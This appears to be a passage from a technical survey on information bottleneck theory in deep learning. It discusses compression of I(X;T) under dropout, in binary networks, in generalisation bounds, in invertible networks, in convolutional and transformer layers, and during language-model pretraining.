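Dropout is a training method that randomly disturbs a layer's activations, usually by setting some of them to zero at each step. Linara Adilova, Bernhard Geiger and Asja Fischer proved in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* that this usual form leaves I(X;T) infinite for continuous inputs and activation functions such as tanh. Sometimes dropout switches off no neurons, and T then carries infinite information about X. A layer of N neurons has 2ᴺ possible patterns of switched-off neurons, so not knowing the pattern can reduce the information by at most N bits, which still leaves it infinite.

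I(X;T) becomes finite if each activation is instead multiplied by continuous noise, such as a Gaussian variable with mean 1. Adilova and colleagues proved this under some conditions, which ReLU networks meet if their inputs are bounded and have a bounded density. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* proves that I(X;T) is always finite under continuous dropout.

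Multiplicative noise grows with the activation, so doubling or halving every activation in the layer leaves I(X;T) unchanged. This is an advantage over the additive noise that Goldfeld and colleagues used, because a fall in I(X;T) can't come from all the activations shrinking by the same factor, although it can still come from clustering.

Adilova and colleagues applied a Gaussian-mixture estimator similar to Goldfeld's to two small networks on MNIST and to ResNet18, a larger convolutional network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. In all three, their estimate fell clearly during training, while a binned estimate for the same network showed no compression. Binning may have hidden compression here, whereas critics of the 2017 experiment suspected that it produced compression that wasn't there. Adilova and colleagues suggest that the compression may not be geometric, or that they had too few samples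 for binning. The second explanation is plausible, since binned estimates for wide layers tend to get stuck at the logarithm of the sample size.

They also used information dropout to train networks with a penalty on I(X;T). A stronger penalty lowered I(X;T), but the strongest raised the test error by 5% and the training error by 10%, because these networks were too compressed to fit even their training data. With a weak penalty, the full-size network compressed during training, whereas in a network with a quarter as many filters, I(X;T) rose throughout and ended at about the same level. A network can evidently reach a given I(X;T) without a compression phase.

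Adilova and colleagues call the link between compression and generalisation questionable. Their estimates of I(X;T) were often orders of magnitude larger than those of I(T;Y), so even after compression the layers were far from minimal. That argument assumes the estimates are roughly right, but Adilova and colleagues had tested the estimator only on simple artificial data. Networks also normally use dropout only during training, and without that noise I(X;T) is usually infinite again.

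### 375 binary networks

*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Maximilian Nothnagel and Bernhard Geiger, May 2026) is the most careful attempt so far to measure compression and accuracy together. In its networks, every neuron in a fully connected hidden layer outputs 1 if its input is positive and 0 otherwise. This step function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would stop training, so the gradient is passed through the neuron unchanged when the neuron's input is between −1 and 1, and set to zero otherwise. The network's input X determines the layer's output T, which is a string of bits, so I(X;T) equals H(T).

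They used four datasets: the 12-bit problem, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They trained three networks for each of 125 combinations of dataset, architecture and weight decay, making 375 networks in total, each trained for 3,000 epochs. The architectures ranged from small fully connected networks to versions of LeNet5, an early convolutional network. They left the convolutional layers in LeNet5 at full precision.

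Nothnagel and Geiger estimated H(T) with the plug-in estimator on validation data and first worked out which layers it could handle. A layer of d binary neurons has k = 2ᵈ possible patterns. According to a theoretical result they cite, the number of samples should be at least of the order of

k² / (log₂ k)²

For ten neurons, the estimate requires about 10,500 samples, close to the 10,000 test images in each of the three image datasets. The 12-bit problem has only about 800 validation patterns, enough for about seven neurons. They also tested the estimator on 1,000 samples of random bits, where it began to fall short at about seven or eight bits per sample. They therefore restricted the image experiments to layers of about ten neurons.

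Nothnagel and Geiger use the same rule to question earlier studies. A layer of eight neurons with 8-bit activations has 2⁶⁴ possible states, or about 10¹⁹, and would need about 10³⁵ samples. Raj and colleagues measured binary layers of 20 neurons, which have about a million possible patterns, with at most 60,000 MNIST images. Nothnagel and Geiger acknowledge that a layer may use far fewer than all its possible states. But the published estimates were close to the logarithm of the sample size, at least early in training and in the early layers, which suggests that they had saturated.

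This objection is strong for MNIST. Even the two-neuron layer that Lorenzen and colleagues measured has 65,536 possible states, nearly as many as the 70,000 images in the dataset. Their mutual information values show how well the layer separates those particular images, not how much information it would carry about handwritten digits in general.

But the objection doesn't apply to the exact results on the 12-bit problem. Its 4,096 equally likely patterns are the whole distribution, so a value of 12 bits means the layer retains everything. Nothnagel and Geiger's estimates for this problem are weaker, because they used only the validation patterns. Two of the four layers they report, with ten and eight neurons, fall outside their own limits. For ten neurons with equally likely patterns, the estimate would be about 1 bit too low. They could have avoided this by running all 4,096 patterns.

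### Falling from the first epoch

Nothnagel and Geiger scored compression much as Chelombiev and colleagues had. Their compression factor is the drop from a layer's highest I(X;T) during training to its average over the last 50 epochs, divided by the highest value. They found some compression on every dataset, and the factor was at least 25% in a large majority of experiments. Weight decay could increase compression, most clearly on the 12-bit problem and CIFAR-10.

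This is good evidence that I(X;T) usually ends below its peak in small binary networks, but weaker evidence for the two phases of the 2017 experiment. In the information planes discussed in detail, I(X;T) was highest in the first epoch. Binary neurons with random weights produce random-looking patterns, which have high entropy, so I(X;T) has little room to rise. In an ordinary network with small random weights, the activations start close together and fill only a few bins, so a binned estimate starts low. This may partly explain the early rise in the 2017 curves.

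The paths also differed between networks. In one MNIST network, I(X;T) fell mostly in the first hundred epochs and ended slightly above log₂ 10 (3.3 bits), which suggests that most images of the same digit shared a single pattern. A LeNet5 network on CIFAR-10 lost information about the input faster than it gained information about the label, and reached only 53% accuracy. In a small FashionMNIST network, the last hidden layer lost information and then regained it until it held about as much as the layer before. It had probably become a one-to-one recoding of that layer, which would make it redundant, but its compression factor was still positive.

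### Retained information and accuracy

Nothnagel and Geiger then compared the final I(X;T) with the final validation accuracy using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A negative value means that networks retaining less about the input tended to be more accurate, as information-bottleneck theory predicts, and a positive value means the opposite.

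| Dataset | Network | Correlation between I(X;T) and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 neurons | −0.761 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5 | −0.642 |
| CIFAR-10 | smaller LeNet5 | −0.262 (not significant) |
| 12-bit problem | hidden layers of 10, 8, 6 and 4 neurons | 0.546 |
| FashionMNIST | hidden layers of 50, 10 and 10 neurons | 0.768 |
| FashionMNIST | fully connected, with a narrow bottleneck layer | 0.857 |

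The table covers only the last hidden layer. The paper reports 19 correlations, including some for earlier layers. At the 5% level, twelve are significantly positive, four are significantly negative, and three are not significant. The more accurate networks therefore retained more information in most groups, although several of the correlations come from different layers of the same networks.

Underfitting explains many of the positive values. A network that has failed to learn the task may map very different inputs to the same pattern, which lowers both I(X;T) and accuracy.

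The highest correlation, 0.857, probably reflects the width of the bottleneck, which was 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 neurons in that group of networks. Two binary neurons have only four patterns, so a network with a two-neuron bottleneck can predict at most four of the ten kinds of clothing and cannot exceed 40% accuracy. The reported p-values are consistent with 15 networks, three at each width, so width was probably the only setting that varied. A wider bottleneck lets more information through and makes better predictions possible. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether a network with enough capacity benefits from discarding detail.

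With weight decay, the sign can depend on which strengths the experimenter tries. Suppose five networks with increasing weight decay retain 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 bits, and their accuracies are 50%, 53%, 55%, 52% and 47%. The penalty first reduces overfitting and then causes underfitting. Among the first three networks the rank correlation is −1, among the last three it is 1, and over all five it is 0.3. Nothnagel and Geiger describe a similar rise and fall in accuracy for the smaller LeNet5 on CIFAR-10, whose correlation was weak. (Their text has I(X;T) falling as weight decay increases in this group, but a figure caption has it rising.)

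The strongest negative correlation has a different origin, because in that MNIST group stronger weight decay raised I(X;T) and lowered accuracy. The sign agrees with the theory, but one would expect a penalty on the weights to simplify the representation, and Nothnagel and Geiger do not explain why I(X;T) rose instead.

A more informative test would separate the two parts of I(X;T). Since T depends on Y only through X,

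I(X;T) = I(T;Y) + I(X;T|Y)

The last term is the superfluous information T carries about the input, beyond what the label accounts for. Overfitting may increase it and underfitting reduces the useful information, I(T;Y), but a correlation with the total does not separate these effects.

### A bound on the generalisation gap

Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues gave the link between compression and generalisation a firmer mathematical basis in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023). Their result concerns the generalisation gap, the average loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data.

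They started from the bound that Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby had proposed. With probability 1 − δ, it limits the gap to

√[ (2^I(X;T) + log(2/δ)) / 2n ]

where n is the number of training examples. The argument for it treats the layers that compute T (the encoder) as fixed before anyone draws the training data. In practice, the encoder learns from those data, and Kawaguchi and colleagues cite a counterexample by Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues (2020) that shows the bound can then fail.

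Suppose half of all images have label 1 and half have label 0, and an encoder memorises its training set. It outputs the correct label for each of its 10,000 training images and 0 for every other image. Its training error is zero, but its error on new images is about 50%. I(X;T) is almost zero, because nearly every possible image produces the same output. With δ = 0.05, the proposed bound would limit the gap between training error and error on new images to less than 2 percentage points. Low I(X;T) therefore does not guarantee generalisation, even when the network fits its training data perfectly.

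For an encoder that really is independent of the training data, Kawaguchi and colleagues proved a bound that is roughly proportional to

√[ (I(X;T|Y) + 1) / n ]

This bound grows much more slowly with the information than the exponential version, and it includes only the superfluous part, which can be zero without any loss of information about the label. It applies, for example, when someone trains the early layers on one dataset, freezes them, and trains the rest on another.

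For an encoder φ that learns from the training set S, the bound becomes roughly proportional to

√[ (I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S) + 1) / n ]

The new term, I(φ;S), is the information the encoder carries about its training set. The memorising encoder stores many bits about each image it memorises, so this term exceeds n and the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) treats the added term as compression of the parameters rather than the representation. The parameters are compressed if a short code can describe them, and an encoder can't carry more information about its training set than the length of that code. The information plane shows only the representation, so it omits the parameter compression that the bound also requires.

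The theorem assumes finite sets of possible inputs and encoders, a bounded loss, and independent training examples from the same distribution as the new data. Kawaguchi and colleagues extend the result to networks with infinite I(X;T) by binning the activations, which adds a penalty to the bound of twice the largest change in the loss that binning could cause. Wider bins reduce the measured information but increase the penalty, so they do not automatically give a better guarantee.

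Because the result is an upper limit, it doesn't imply that a network with a high I(X;T) will generalise badly. Kawaguchi and colleagues say that controlling the information is "not the only or necessary way" to control the gap. A small gap also doesn't imply good predictions. A network that always gives the same answer does equally badly on old and new data, so it has almost no gap.

Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that those with higher I(X;T), averaged over layers, tended to have larger gaps between training and test loss, as the theory predicts. The rank correlation was 0.85. Nothnagel and Geiger, who studied binary networks, measured accuracy instead. Underfitting lowers accuracy even when the gap is small, so the two sets of results can both be right.

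Adding the information in the weights raised the rank correlation only slightly, to 0.86. It raised the linear correlation more, to 0.85 for the best combined measure, compared with 0.21 for I(X;T) averaged over layers and 0.72 for the layer with the lowest I(X;T). These correlations are across networks that differed in architecture, weight decay and batch size, any of which might affect both the information and the gap. The networks were deterministic, and Kawaguchi and colleagues added noise to the activations only to measure the information. Their results therefore support a link between the gap and geometric compression at a chosen noise level, but don't establish a link between the gap and the true I(X;T).

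In *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024) find the bounds based on I(X;T) unconvincing. An earlier bound has a term proportional to the number of possible representations divided by √n, where n is the number of training examples. With ten binary neurons and 10,000 examples, this ratio is about 10, but the gap between training and test error rates can't exceed 1. They write that the 2023 bound has similar shortcomings. They also share Amjad and Geiger's objection that I(X;T) can be the same whether the boundary between classes in the representation is simple or tangled.

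They propose to measure instead how many bits it takes to describe the representations of the training examples and an equal number of new examples together. For K classes, their bound has the form

2 √[ (2 × description length + K + 2) / n ]

The code must treat training and new examples alike. The memorising encoder gives 1 for many training images and 0 for all new ones, so describing its outputs with such a code takes thousands of bits, and the bound again gives no useful guarantee. Unlike I(X;T), this measure can be finite for deterministic networks with continuous activations, because the code may be slightly inexact. It also covers clustering as a special case, which gives geometric compression a possible theoretical role in generalisation.

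### Networks that discard nothing until the last step

If compression were necessary for generalisation, a network whose hidden layers could not lose information should generalise badly. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built such a network and trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

Each block of the i-RevNet splits its input into two halves, a and b. It passes b on unchanged and replaces a with a + F(b), where F is a small convolutional network. Because the output includes b, a can be recovered by calculating F(b) and subtracting it, even if F isn't invertible. For example, if a = 3, b = 2 and F squares its input, the output is 2 and 7, and 7 − 2² gives back 3. Ordinary networks lose information when they reduce the resolution of an image, but the i-RevNet keeps all the values by moving neighbouring pixels into separate channels.

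Only the final step discards information. It averages the activations over the image, applies ReLU and projects the result onto the 1,000 classes. Jacobsen and colleagues compared two versions of the network with a standard ResNet and a RevNet, an earlier design that uses similar blocks but is not fully invertible.

| Network | Error on ImageNet | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 24.7% | 26 million |
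| RevNet | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, wider version | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, similar size | 26.7% | 29 million |

The wider invertible network matched the ResNet's error rate but needed about seven times as many parameters. The one similar in size to the ResNet had an error rate 2 percentage points higher. Jacobsen and colleagues think more tuning could narrow the difference, since they explored few settings. Invertibility may therefore increase errors or require more parameters, but these networks clearly generalise, so a fall in I(X;T) in the hidden layers is not necessary for generalisation, even on a large and difficult image task. Saxe and colleagues had already found linear networks that generalised without measured compression.

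The i-RevNet's representations still contracted with depth, and the classes became easier to separate with a linear function. Some differences between images shrank so much that the inverse is very sensitive to small changes, but Jacobsen and colleagues could still reconstruct the inputs despite rounding errors. Adding noise to the activations before measuring I(X;T) would probably make it appear to fall from layer to layer, even though the network itself loses no information. Geometric compression may therefore help a network classify without any loss of information.

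In his 2020 survey, Geiger listed six studies that argued against a causal link between compression and generalisation. One was by Shwartz-Ziv himself, with Alexander Alemi, on infinitely wide networks. Geiger found the evidence for a causal link less convincing than the evidence against it, and concluded that a good representation need not be minimal. He also noted that convolutional layers appeared to act as invertible functions on their datasets throughout training, although nobody had designed them to do so.

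## Do deeper layers of large networks keep less of the input?

Because of the data-processing inequality, a deeper layer of a feedforward network can't keep more information about the input than an earlier one. How much less it keeps in a large network is still unclear. At that scale researchers measure how activations are arranged, or how well a decoder can reconstruct the input from a layer, and neither is the mutual information I(X;T) between the input and the layer. In most image classifiers, later layers are harder to decode, but layers with random weights are often about as hard to decode as trained ones. In language models, some measures fall with depth, some rise and some do both.

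Deeper layers can hold less of the input than earlier ones even without training. For example, a pooling step that keeps only the largest of four neighbouring values discards the other three from the first epoch onwards. The data processing inequality already rules out a rise in I(X;T) from layer to layer, so finding that it falls is mainly a check on the estimator. The size of the fall is more informative, as is the part of it due to training, which has to be measured by comparison with a network with random weights.

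### Information planes for convolutional networks

In *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Rényi's Entropy* (2019), Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues drew the information plane for every layer of VGG16, a convolutional network with 16 weight layers, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They used matrix-based entropy, which measures how spread out a set of activation vectors is, and calculated it on batches of 100 images, so no entropy could exceed log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. For each hidden layer, they chose the kernel width that made the similarities between images agree best with the labels.

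On the training images, several layers showed a fitting phase followed by a compression phase. On the test images, the fitting phase was still clear, but only the output layer compressed. The mutual information estimate fell from each layer to the next, with one exception, and the early layers differed from one another much less than the later ones did.

Both results may reflect clustering by class. If each of the ten classes formed one tight, well-separated cluster, the entropy of a layer would be log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, whatever else its activations contained. Fitting the kernel width to the labels pushes the entropy estimate towards this value as the classes separate. The network classified almost all of its training images correctly but only about 90% of the test images, so its clusters were probably tighter on the training images.

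Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest that compression may be linked to overfitting. In a smaller network trained on MNIST, they checked when training would have ended under early stopping, which halts training once accuracy on held-out data stops improving. The strictest stopping rule would have ended training before several layers began to compress. By then the network had nearly reached its best held-out accuracy, which counts somewhat against the claim that compression explains generalisation, though this evidence concerns only timing.

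They also used their results to answer Cheng and colleagues, who argued in 2018 that I(X;T) in wide layers stays close to H(X) and barely changes. The matrix-based estimate did change, but it can fall even when every image still has its own activation vector, so the change doesn't refute an argument about Shannon information.

Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, tried to estimate Shannon information in a convolutional network by first reducing the number of dimensions. Their network classified MNIST digits and had three convolutional and two fully connected layers. It was far smaller than VGG16, but its layers were still too wide for ordinary estimators. To keep the information finite, they applied a small amount of multiplicative random noise to each layer's activations. They then compressed each image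 to four numbers with an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct its input from a short code), and each layer's output to four numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. They used a nearest-neighbour estimator to measure the mutual information between the two sets of four numbers.

Butakov and colleagues saw "no clear large-scale compression phase". Information in the layers rose and fell over several phases, and the number of phases seemed to vary from layer to layer. The first switch from fitting to compression came when the loss began to fall faster. The 2017 experiment showed a different pattern, with compression beginning only after the training error was already small.

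The weak point is the reduction to four numbers. By the data-processing inequality, the information between the two codes can't exceed the information between the image and the layer, so an accurate estimate of the first is a lower bound on the second. But Butakov and colleagues prove that this bound can be arbitrarily loose. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one with a variance of 100 that is unrelated to the image, and one with a variance of 1 that carries all the information about it. Principal component analysis with one component keeps only the first neuron, so the estimate is zero. Butakov and colleagues cite an earlier study that found about 12 or 13 underlying dimensions in MNIST images, so four numbers probably leave out a good deal. If the estimate falls during training, it may mean only that information has moved out of the four directions with the greatest variance.

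The method was accurate when validated on artificial images of rectangles and blurred spots, but those images had only two or four underlying dimensions. Its accuracy there doesn't show that four dimensions are enough for a trained layer.

### How well can a decoder reconstruct a layer's own input?

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, avoided estimating mutual information and asked a more local question. A convolutional layer applies the same filters to every small patch of its input. If a patch covers 3 × 3 positions and 128 channels, it contains 1,152 values, and a layer with 128 filters turns it into 128 numbers. Spiridonov and colleagues trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from those numbers, after the layer's normalisation and activation function. They call the result recoverability:

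R² = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the patches)

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the decoder does no better than always guessing the average patch. Each decoder was fitted on patches from 40,000 images and tested on patches from 8,000 others.

The method was applied to nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Among layers whose filters cover more than one position, recoverability started close to 1.0 and had dropped to 0.1–0.4 by the final layer in seven networks: VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50, GoogLeNet, SqueezeNet, AlexNet and DenseNet121. It fell only to 0.66 in MobileNetV2. In EfficientNet-B0 it rose at the end, from 0.49 to 0.79.

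The amount a layer has to squeeze into each output explains the fall better than depth does, and deep layers often have to squeeze in more. Spiridonov and colleagues measured this as effective compression, the number of principal components that account for 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches, divided by the number of output channels. Four layers in the same stage of ResNet50 each read patches of 1,152 values and output 128 numbers, but their effective compression differs because their inputs vary in different numbers of directions.

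| Layer, in order of depth | Effective compression | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Second | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Third | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | 7.6 | 0.38 |

The rank correlation between effective compression and recoverability ranged from −0.55 to −0.91 in the eight networks with enough layers to analyse. Depth correlated more strongly with recoverability than effective compression did in VGG16 (−0.97) and GoogLeNet (−0.81), which repeat one type of layer. But its correlations were weak and not significant in ResNet50 (−0.28) and MobileNetV2 (−0.18), which alternate between narrow and wide layers. Effective compression is therefore the more consistent predictor.

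### Trained and random weights

Spiridonov and colleagues tested how much of the loss comes from training by replacing the trained weights of one layer at a time with random ones and feeding that layer the same patches. Averaged over layers, trained weights scored lower than random weights in eight of the nine ImageNet networks. Most differences were small. The largest was −0.103, in AlexNet, and four were smaller than 0.01, which they say the choice of decoder could have caused. In ResNet18 trained on the smaller CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets, trained weights scored higher, by 0.039 and 0.035.

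A difference near zero can result from opposing effects of training that nearly cancel. Spiridonov and colleagues copied single properties of the trained weights onto random ones. Copying the singular vectors, the directions a weight matrix picks out, raised recoverability in 11 of 13 networks. Copying the singular values, which set how strongly the matrix scales each direction, lowered it in all 13, as did matching how often each channel is active. In ResNet50, the three changes were +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022, while the net effect of training was −0.003. Training apparently aligns the filters with directions that help reconstruction, but it also scales those directions unevenly and silences more of the outputs.

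However, the random layer receives patches produced by trained earlier layers, so this comparison measures only the effect of training on one layer's weights, not its effect on that layer's input. The effect on the input can be much larger. In the last layer of VGG16, recoverability was 0.98 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 after training on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. Averaged over all layers, the gap between the two networks was 0.124 with trained weights and 0.123 with random ones, so it must come almost entirely from the layers' inputs.

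In Spiridonov's measure, X is the layer's own input, so a high score in a late layer can be misleading. If earlier layers have reduced the photographs to a few directions that separate ten classes, the next layer can pass on those directions almost perfectly and score close to 1, even though little of the photographs remains. I(X;T) would be low in that case, because its X is the original image.

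The measure can also understate how much a layer keeps. Neighbouring patches overlap, so a 3 × 3 filter reads most input values at nine different positions, and information the decoder can't recover from the output at one position may still be present at the others. The ResNet50 layers in the table have 128 input and 128 output channels, so each patch has nine times as many values as the output computed from it. But where such a layer keeps the resolution, its complete output has as many values as its complete input. ResNets also add the input of each block to its output, so information that a convolution discards can still reach later layers.

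Like other measures of usable information, recoverability depends on the decoder. Spiridonov and colleagues tried wider, nonlinear decoders on a sample of layers, and the reconstruction kept improving wherever the layer was a real bottleneck. The published values are therefore lower bounds on what a stronger decoder could recover. The difference between trained and random weights was more stable and kept its sign in 18 of 20 cases.

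Even with the best possible decoder, R² and mutual information can rank two layers in opposite orders, because R² gives more weight to input coordinates with larger variance. Suppose an input has one coordinate with variance 100 and ten with variance 1, all independent and Gaussian. One layer passes on only the high-variance coordinate, and another passes on only the other ten. Both add noise of variance 1 to each coordinate they pass on. The first layer carries about 3.3 bits and has an R² of 0.90, while the second carries 5 bits and has an R² of 0.05.

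Spiridonov and colleagues compared trained and random filters in a model where they could calculate exactly both the information the filters carried and how well the input could be reconstructed. They treated patches from four layers of ResNet18 as Gaussian, with the covariances of the real patches, and added noise to the filters' output. In three of the four layers, the trained filters carried less information than random ones at every noise level, for example 206 bits against 261 in one layer at the lowest level. But in two of those three, patches were easier to reconstruct from the trained filters when there was little noise. This suggests that training can reduce the information a layer passes on while making its input easier to recover. The result covers only four layers of one network, without their activation functions and with noise that the real network lacks.

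### Residual connections and the entropy dip in language models

Most language models are transformers. A transformer holds one vector for each token (a word or part of a word) and updates all of them in a series of blocks. Each block calculates a correction F(h) from the current vectors h and adds it to them:

h′ = h + F(h)

A residual connection adds a block's input h to the change F(h) that the block computes, which often makes it hard for the block to lose information. Two different inputs, h₁ and h₂, give the same output only if F(h₁) and F(h₂) differ by exactly as much as h₁ and h₂ do, in the opposite direction. If F always changes less than its input does, this can't happen and the block loses nothing, so depth alone doesn't imply a loss. Trained blocks need not meet this condition.

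The data-processing inequality still holds in a network with residual connections, because each block's output, h′ = h + F(h), is a function of its input h. But the inequality applies only to the vectors for all tokens taken together. A single token's vector can gain information about the input from one block to the next, because attention copies information into it from other tokens. The sum h + F(h) can also contain more information about the input than F(h) does, because it includes h. Measured information can therefore rise with depth at a single token, or inside a block, without any measurement error.

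*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a rise. The experiment ran 262,144 sentences through Llama 3.2-1B and estimated the entropy of the hidden states at fixed token positions, which was higher in deeper layers. The paper attributes this to successive blocks adding information about the surrounding text, which fits how attention works. The result doesn't show that the model as a whole retains more of the text in deeper layers.

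In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) measured a different quantity, which they call prompt entropy. It is the matrix-based entropy of the vectors for all tokens in one prompt, with the dot product as the measure of similarity between two vectors. Prompt entropy is high when these vectors point in many directions, and it involves no comparison between different inputs.

In Pythia-410M, a model that predicts each token from the ones before it, prompt entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and then rose again. The dip deepened during training, and among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, it was deeper in the larger ones. BERT, which predicts a missing word from the text on both sides, kept a high entropy throughout. Four image transformers had no drastic change at mid-depth either, but AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, had a dip like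 Pythia's. Skean and colleagues conclude that predicting a sequence in order causes the dip. However, the language model Mamba is also trained to predict the next token, and its curve was much flatter, so the training objective can't be the whole explanation.

Prompt entropy rises again in later blocks, so it can't be the mutual information I(X;T), which never increases from one block to the next when T includes the vectors for all tokens.

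Skean and colleagues also measured entropy at several points inside each block. The entropy of the corrections had dropped little, and the marked drop came when the residual connection added them to the existing vectors. The researchers interpret this drop as filtering out noise, but addition can lower the entropy without removing any information. For example, two tokens with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a matrix-based entropy of 1 bit. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which point in nearly the same direction, and the entropy falls to about 0.02 bits. Subtracting (10, 10) restores the original vectors exactly.

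The same example counts against a theorem in the paper, that I(X;Z) can't exceed H(Z), where Z is the representation. Skean and colleagues interpret H(Z) as matrix-based entropy across a set of prompts. If the two shifted vectors represented two equally likely prompts, they would identify the prompt perfectly and carry 1 bit about it, more than forty times their matrix-based entropy. The inequality is true for the Shannon entropy of a discrete representation, but not for the matrix-based entropy that Skean and colleagues measured.

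Their practical finding doesn't depend on this interpretation. On 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts, some intermediate layer nearly always gave better results than the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. They take this as a sign that the middle layers discard noise and keep what matters. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes the link between the dip and the quality of the representation. In its tests, the layers at 40% to 60% of the network's depth, around the dip and just after it, represented meaning poorly, and the particular words used influenced them most.

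Information about the target may change with depth differently from information about the input. *The Generalization Ridge* (2025) estimated I(T;Y) while Qwen-2.5-0.5B and LLaMA-3.1-8B each generated 50 tokens, and found it higher in the early and intermediate layers than in the late ones. If the late layers do lose relevant information about the text to come, bottleneck theory doesn't predict this for a well-trained network. But the estimate is based on similarities between sequences, so the information may still be present in the late layers and only be harder to detect.

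### Is pre-training a form of compression?

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, make the most direct claim for bottleneck theory in language models. They write that training first expands a model's representations and then compresses them towards the theoretical optimum. But they measure change during training and average over all layers, so their results don't show whether deeper layers keep less of the input.

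The method is a soft version of binning. It scales the hidden state for each token to length 1 and compares it with 100 random directions. Each state contributes to all 100 bins, one for each direction, and contributes most to the closest ones. The entropy of the resulting distribution measures how widely the states are spread. The estimate of I(X;T) is this entropy minus the average entropy of states that share the same input label. In the simplest version, the label X is the current token and Y is the next token. Other versions use sequences of two, three or four tokens on each side, but no more, because longer contexts are too rare to count.

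In OLMo2 7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model with published checkpoints from throughout training, the estimates of I(X;T) and I(T;Y) both rose at first. As the loss began to level off, I(X;T) started to fall slowly while I(T;Y) held steady. With sequences of three or four tokens, both fell in this second phase. The 32-billion-parameter version followed a similar path, but the 1-billion version oscillated and drifted slowly away from the optimum.

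Size doesn't fully explain the difference. In the Pythia family, the 1.4-billion-parameter model went through both phases, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger model was undertrained, since the Pythia models were trained on only about 7.5% as much text as the smallest OLMo2 model.

The estimate can fall even if the models still retain their input. For example, if a model learns to represent river banks and savings banks differently, its states for "bank" spread out over more directions. This raises the entropy of the states given that word and can lower the estimated information about the token, even though every state still identifies the word. Conklin and colleagues report that in larger models, a smaller share of the measured information is about the current token and a larger share is about its context,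 which fits this reading.

The low estimates also show how much the method leaves out. With 100 bins, an estimate can't exceed about 6.6 bits. In the finished models, the highest estimate of information about the current token was 15% of that, or about 1 bit. But the vector that a model starts from identifies the token exactly, and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens can have an entropy of 10 bits or more.

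The optimum is also uncertain. Conklin and colleagues couldn't calculate the true information curve for large vocabularies, so they used the line I(T;Y) = I(X;T) as the limit and measured how optimal a model is by the ratio of the two quantities. They acknowledge that the true curve may lie below this line. The line is also a limit only if X includes the whole context. If X is only the current token, I(T;Y) could in principle exceed I(X;T), because the hidden state depends on earlier tokens too, and these may help to predict the next one. Being close to the line is therefore weak evidence of optimal compression.

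Across 47 open models, those with less measured information about the current token tended to score higher on six benchmarks (rank correlation −0.38), and the ratio was a better predictor (0.52). The ratio did not predict how well models followed instructions. The models also differ in their training data and methods. A model that uses context better would probably score higher on the benchmarks and lower on the token measure, whether or not it had discarded anything.

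## Do recurrent hidden states discard the past that does not help prediction?

Ordinary training doesn't seem to make recurrent hidden states discard this information. In the most informative experiment, recurrent networks trained to predict a noisy oscillator kept information about the past that did not help prediction, while networks trained with noise on the hidden state came close to the best possible trade-off between retaining little of the past and predicting well. But the figures for the ordinary networks depend on noise that the experimenters added after training, so they don't measure how much of the past those networks retain.

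When a recurrent network's task is prediction, the past of the sequence is the input X in the bottleneck objective, and the future is the target Y. The hidden state h should therefore carry few bits about the past (I_past) and many about the future (I_future). Since h is computed from the past alone, the data-processing inequality implies that I_future cannot exceed either I_past or the mutual information between the past and the future.

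### Predictive information

Bialek and Tishby (1999), in *Predictive Information*, gave this last quantity its name. Let S(T) be the entropy of a stretch of the sequence of length T, and suppose the statistics of the sequence don't change over time. A past and a future of length T then have entropy S(T) each and S(2T) together, so the predictive information is

I_pred(T) = 2S(T) − S(2T)

For long stretches, entropy grows in proportion to length. For example, each flip of a fair coin adds one bit, so S(T) = T and the predictive information is 2T − 2T = 0. The proportional part of the entropy always cancels. The remainder grows more slowly than T, so the share of the past's information that bears on the future shrinks towards zero as the past gets longer.

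Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely. A record of 100 flips contains about 75 bits, of which a little over 2 are informative about the next 100 flips. A record of 10,000 flips contains about 7,200 bits, of which only about 5.5 are informative about the next 10,000. A predictor needs the number of heads in the record but can forget their order, because the order doesn't help predict later flips.

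Bialek and Tishby distinguish three kinds of sequence by how predictive information grows with length. It levels off if only the recent past matters, or if the sequence is periodic. It grows with the logarithm of the length if the past gradually reveals a fixed number of unknown parameters, as with the coin. It can also grow as a power of the length. Statistical analyses of long texts suggested that it grows with the square root of the number of letters, since longer texts reveal new kinds of structure, such as phrases in addition to words.

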